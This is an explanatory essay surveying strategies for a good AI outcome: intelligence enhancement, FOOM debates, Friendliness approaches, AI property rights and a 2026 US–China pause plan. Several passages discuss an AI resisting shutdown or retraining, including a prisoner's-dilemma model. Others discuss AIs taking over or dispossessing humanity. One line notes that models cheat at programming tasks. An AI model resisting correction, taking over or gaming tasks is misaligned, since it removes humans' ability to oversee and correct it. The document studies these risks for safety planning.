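Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, starts with a thought experiment called the reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He adds that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones, as surgery requires more than stabbing, and that people may get only one attempt at AI, so they have to think the problem through beforehand. Enhanced people could also provide much of what others want from AI, such as cures for diseases, which would weaken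 the motive for building it.

In his second part he collected reasons why enhancement might make things worse. He did not believe all of them, but some gave him "real pause". One possible answer to the reversal test is that institutions have adapted to people as they are and might regulate a suddenly more intelligent population badly. More importantly, research that makes AI more capable may benefit more from extra brainpower than research that makes it safe. Researchers making AI more capable can try many ideas in parallel and quickly see which work, but the hardest safety problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to experiment on. Changing laws and public opinion also takes persuasion and patient work, which a higher IQ speeds up less.

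Enhancement would not be enough even if it sped up safety research as much as AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 30 years away and the knowledge to make it safe is 60 years away. Enhancement that doubles the speed of both brings them to 15 and 30 years. Dangerous AI still arrives first, and the disaster comes 15 years sooner. Enhancement can change the result only if it speeds up safety research more than AI development or if something else slows AI development, which is why its advocates usually combine it with a halt.

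They differ over who should receive enhancement. A small team could consist of people with a known commitment to safety, but Benson-Tilsen assumes enhancement will be open to everyone, because restricting it would be impractical and ethically problematic. His version must therefore work whatever careers the children choose.

This strategy also has to be politically possible. Dai assumed in 2011 that every strategy would have similar public relations problems. *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) proposed the field to effective altruists. One reader complained that their forum had already argued about it many times, and asked for great care because discussions of eugenics affect whether people feel welcome there.

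### What embryo selection can deliver

A commenter on *Modest Superintelligences* estimated in 2012 that choosing the best of six embryos might add 8–12 IQ points, if a test could rank them perfectly. The best of six random draws is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, the genetic standard deviation among one couple's embryos is about 7.5 points, so the gain is about 9.5 points, which is within the commenter's range.

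Real scores explain only part of the genetic variation. One that accounted for a tenth of all variation in IQ would give about 4 points. Adding more embryos brings diminishing returns. With a perfect test, the best of 100 would gain about 19 points, only twice as much as the best of six. These figures are predictions, not measured gains. Companies already screen embryos for disease risk, but the resulting children are still too young to show what selection for intelligence would do for adult researchers.

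Larger gains would need new methods. One is to grow eggs from stem cells and repeat the editing or selection in the laboratory, without waiting for each generation to grow up. In 2011 a commenter on the outline cited a forecast that usable eggs and sperm could be made from stem cells within a decade. This was still one of the missing steps in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One participant guessed that spending $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong method in 5 or 10 years. Another's wild guess was that even gains of 20–30 points were about 50 years away, because a lightly modified generation would first have to grow up healthy.

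Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* (2025), someone whose company was working on making many edits at once in embryos and adults reported slow but significant progress. They still thought the most likely solution was for smart people to work on AI safety now, but they did not want a pause to come when nobody had a plan for using it.

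Pauses under discussion are short compared with the time a person takes to grow up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. A child conceived at the beginning of 2027 would be 12 when 2040 began. Dai has argued that the value of a pause may grow faster than its length, partly because each enhanced group that reaches adulthood could speed up the work. If selection began at once and researchers started work at 25, a 15-year pause would produce no enhanced researchers, while a 40-year pause would produce about fifteen successive year groups of them.

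## AI programmed from scratch comes first

An AI programmed from scratch will protect human values only if its makers manage to give it that aim, or if something in its nature or situation leads it to leave people alone. An upload, by contrast, starts with a person's values, and an enhanced child grows up among people. Dai's four dimensions are the size of the project that builds the AI, how secretive the project is, whether its builders planned for a good outcome, and whether one AI pulls ahead of all the others.

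### Who builds it, and how openly

A project's size and secrecy affect who can check the AI and who can copy it. Working openly lets outsiders find mistakes but also makes the methods available to rivals and careless people, while secrecy prevents both.

By late 2026 the organizations building AI are large corporations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Most of the chips are in data centres that *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares in size to small cities. A small organization can therefore hardly compete.

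The companies are between Dai's two extremes on secrecy, since they sell access to their models but hold back stronger ones. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) covered a large set of mathematical results from a model OpenAI had not released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the work without being able to copy the AI.

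Governments have begun to intervene, which blurs Dai's distinction between corporate and national projects. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

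### Would one AI pull ahead?

The distinction between a "competitive" and a "local" FOOM comes from the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which Sotala (2013) summarized in *AI-Foom Debate Summary*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could grow within weeks, largely by its own efforts, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson replied that single teams have got far ahead on narrow problems, but never on something as broad as general mental capacity.

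They disagreed first about what makes a mind capable. Hanson emphasised content, the many facts, routines and strategies a mind has learned. He compared a mind to New York. A new city with a better street plan would attract few people, because most of New York's value comes from what it already contains. Content accumulates gradually, and people who share it progress faster than someone working alone.

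Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design. Humans and chimpanzees have mostly the same brain areas, and a human brain is only four times as large, yet four chimpanzees together can't match one human's abilities. A few improvements in design might therefore take an AI far beyond us. Hanson calculated that twenty insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research, and doubted that even such a series would let one AI take over the world.

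They also disagreed about how much a project needs from everyone else. Sotala borrows a formula from computing, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on one ability, and that ability becomes n times better, the group's overall performance improves by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). Suppose f is 0.9 and an AI makes the group's software research a thousand times better. The group improves slightly less than tenfold, because it still has to wait for other people's chips and electricity. Yudkowsky pointed to molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. A group that had them could make its own chips and power, so it wouldn't have to wait for anyone else. Hanson thought production might remain global even then, for ordinary economic reasons.

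Events up to late 2026 mostly favour Hanson. Modern AIs depend on enormous amounts of content, and no company is far ahead of the others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. But Hanson also thought it reasonable that people would have to code much of an AI's knowledge by hand, whereas today's systems learn it from raw text.

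Yudkowsky's scenario requires AI to improve AI, and this has started. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

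*The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of whether such feedback leads to an explosion. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. If AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency doubles the rate of work, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is 2, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, at twice the rate, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long, so progress slows.

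In January 2026, Assadi put the probability that r had recently been above 1 at perhaps 50%. But he put the chance of a rapid explosion at 5–10%, because the supply of chips had been growing and would be nearly fixed during an explosion. Most of the acceleration that METR measured came later, but it doesn't refute him, since companies were adding chips at the same time.

### Planning for a good outcome

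If one AI might end up in control, its builders have to decide what goals to give it. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, posted in July 2013, Dai explained why he thought this was so hard. An AI that will shape the whole universe needs a correct account of which arrangements of matter are valuable, which depends on unsolved questions about consciousness and much else. It also needs sound theories of decision-making and knowledge, or it may keep making the same mistakes forever.

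Programmers who specify values by hand would have to answer all these questions first. Philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries, and the programmers would also have to foresee questions that nobody has asked yet. Dai mentioned the problems raised by minds that can be copied. An AI told to give every person an equal share, for example, would need a rule for whether a million copies of one person should get one share or a million.

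Another approach, which includes coherent extrapolated volition, is to have the AI work out what people would want on reflection. Dai's 2013 post discusses a related design, in which the AI uses the minds of human philosophers as a "black box" and its builders don't understand how philosophy works. That lack of understanding would make the design hard to test. Such an AI also seems to need superhuman power before it can get any answers, so its builders couldn't test it safely, and it might cause a disaster while it still lacked those answers.

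A commenter suggested giving the AI the goal of carrying out whatever a certain program eventually recommends. The program would contain uploaded researchers with plenty of time, and people could test the uploads beforehand. The AI would protect the program without knowing its conclusions. Dai admitted that he had misunderstood the idea at first, but he was fairly convinced that brain-inspired AI would arrive before accurate uploads, so anyone who waited for uploads would be too late.

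The remaining approach is to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach. So few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence that it was too hard. But he saw no clear hint of how to start, so he still thought humans should become smarter first.

Companies in 2026 instead train a model on a large body of text, then reward it for behaving as they want, in OpenAI's case partly according to a written specification. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post about wealth after the Singularity, expected this to continue up to superintelligence, with AIs that serve their users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. People would still be in charge, so they could postpone the philosophy. Another commenter answered that models that cheat at programming tasks haven't absorbed their instructions,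 so the training may fail when it matters most. The post's author added that OpenAI's specification is for chatbots and hardly addresses an AI that could seize power.

### Good outcomes that nobody planned

If nobody plans, or the plan fails, people need some other protection. A commenter on the outline proposed that rapid self-improvement might be theoretically impossible, even for an AI that fully understands its own code. Dai asked whether such an AI would still become superintelligent eventually. If so, he said, there must be some reason it doesn't take humans apart at that point, which might be one of the four already on his list. The commenter agreed and chose ordinary game theory from the list.

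Objective morality would protect people only if discovering moral truths changed an AI's goals, which is doubtful. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that can predict how many paperclips each of its possible actions would produce. If an engineer connects it to motors so that it always takes the action with the highest predicted count, it will pursue paperclips however intelligent it becomes. It might learn all moral truths and use them only to predict how people will behave. Dai acknowledged in 2013 that superintelligences might naturally become philosophical, but saw no way to be confident of this in advance.

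AIs' values might also converge. AIs that deal with one another for a long time could all come to value honesty and cooperation, because those that don't would lose their partners. Yudkowsky objects that AIs would most predictably converge on means, since nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to acquire matter and energy, which makes it a competitor of humanity. Two years after the outline, a commenter wrote that they would be "beyond shocked" if either objective morality or converging values turned out to be real. The commenter also had trouble imagining AIs that reproduce and vary as evolution requires.

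Training on human writing could also give AIs values similar to ours. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects even unaligned AIs to share human social and moral concepts, and Assadi finds the values of most leading models closer to his own than the average person's are. But an AI can understand kindness without being kind, and the resemblance comes partly from companies deliberately training their models to behave well.

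Acausal game theory concerns minds that cannot communicate but can predict each other. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips has defeated humanity, while elsewhere, perhaps in another Everett branch, people have built Friendly AI and control similar resources. Those people are willing to make some paperclips for the victorious AI, but only if they predict that it would spare the people it defeated. If sparing them takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and it sees a 1% chance that the others will use a millionth of theirs to make paperclips in return, its expected gain is ten times what it gives up.

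Dai credited the idea to comments by Carl Shulman and Vladimir Nesov, and said Gary Drescher had described a different acausal reason for AIs to treat us ethically. *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* traces related arguments to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson, and cites Nate Soares's reply that decision theory will not save us. The main difficulty is that the bargain needs parties who will reliably reward the AI. Dai has pointed out that nothing people do today would bind their descendants to do so. The AI must also decide whether to spare humanity during its takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict such distant minds.

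Dai took the reason based on ordinary game theory, which doesn't require distant partners, from Hanson. Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares the future to choosing a country for retirement. Retirees mainly want their neighbours to respect their property and don't much care about the neighbours' other values. If AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with us, people could live comfortably on what they own.

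In the debate, Yudkowsky objected that AIs as a group might gain by eliminating slow and defenceless humans. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that they could not easily exterminate people while preserving those institutions. Yudkowsky thought much human cooperation depends on a sense of honour, which AIs might lack.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Owners want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI wants to stop them. With invented numbers, each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides could gain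 from trade. If trade adds 10 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, that payoff rises to 13, while a surprise attack still yields 5. Conflict could still happen, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, but mutual peace is now also a stable outcome.

This requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs may still hire humans for minor tasks when the AIs' own time is too valuable to spend on them. But as with Hanson's contract lawyers, the pay might be too low to keep a human alive.

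Assadi's argument also covers people who only own property, because an AI that helped rob them would weaken the rule protecting its own property. He compares humans to Alaskans, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution, but everyone would then wonder whose wealth would be taken next.

*On Owning Galaxies* objects that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours, as people ignore a dog's claim to a tree it has marked. The comparison with Alaska is weak here because Texans would have reason to worry if the other states robbed Alaska, but AIs that robbed only humans might all feel safe. Assadi replies that the boundary between humans and AIs will be less clear if AIs join the economy gradually and work in mixed organizations. He accepts that the protection fails if one AI takes off alone or if AIs coordinate almost perfectly.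 The protection therefore depends on something like Hanson's view of takeoff.

Even if it works, people would get less than they would from a successful plan. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares trading with the world economy to having one whose main goal is to please you.

### The success stories of 2019

In 2019 Dai described five AI safety "success stories", scenarios in which researchers hoped their work would contribute to a good future. This time he estimated what each would require.

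| Story | What the AI does | Difficulty of making it safe | Reliance on human safety | Lead needed over other AIs | Strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Takes over the world and acts on human values | Very high | Low | High | No |
| Pivotal Tool | Performs one decisive task, then waits for instructions | Medium | High | High | No |
| Corrigible Contender | Follows its users' wishes and competes with other AIs | High | High | None | No |
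| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Cures diseases and solves other problems while stronger AI waits | Low | Medium | None | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Helps a leading project extend its lead | Low | Medium | Low | No |

"Human safety" here means that the people in control have good judgment and don't misuse their power. The Sovereign Singleton is the hardest to make safe, but depends least on its owners' behaviour afterwards. A Pivotal Tool is easier to build and gives its owners enormous power. One commenter thought careful owners could use it to shut down dangerous projects and so avoid most later problems. Another answered that careful owners make failure less likely, but success still depends on them. The Corrigible Contender is the only one that can't give up any capability for safety, because it must keep up with rivals.

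All the planned approaches in the 2011 outline aim for an AI that has the right values or can find them. The 2019 stories add AIs that take instructions, including limited ones that only buy time or help with research. They also include global coordination. In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, world powers agree to limit AI until researchers know how to build a safe superintelligence. Dai credited this story to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who replied that strong coordination might not be needed if the safe AI could compete with unsafe ones. The 2019 stories leave out unplanned outcomes. One reader wanted to add "semi-success stories", including one in which an unfriendly AI spares people for its own reasons.

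The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal for delaying superintelligence, combines several of these stories. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not acted. According to *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote part of the scenario, the two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than ten years to build a decisive AI with them, so the agreement must achieve its purpose within that time.

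Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s when AIs are about as able as the best human minds. They keep these AIs under guard in secure data centres and use them to cure diseases and work out how to make stronger AI safe. Around 2040, if the countries are certain that the AIs are safe, they give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. So the plan starts with Interim Quality-of-Life Improvers and Research Assistants and ends with an AI that has some of a sovereign's power.

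The politics are the weakest part, because the scenario assumes that the United States makes good choices. A commenter on the project's announcement doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies rather than take them over. The agreement also has to last for more than a decade. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
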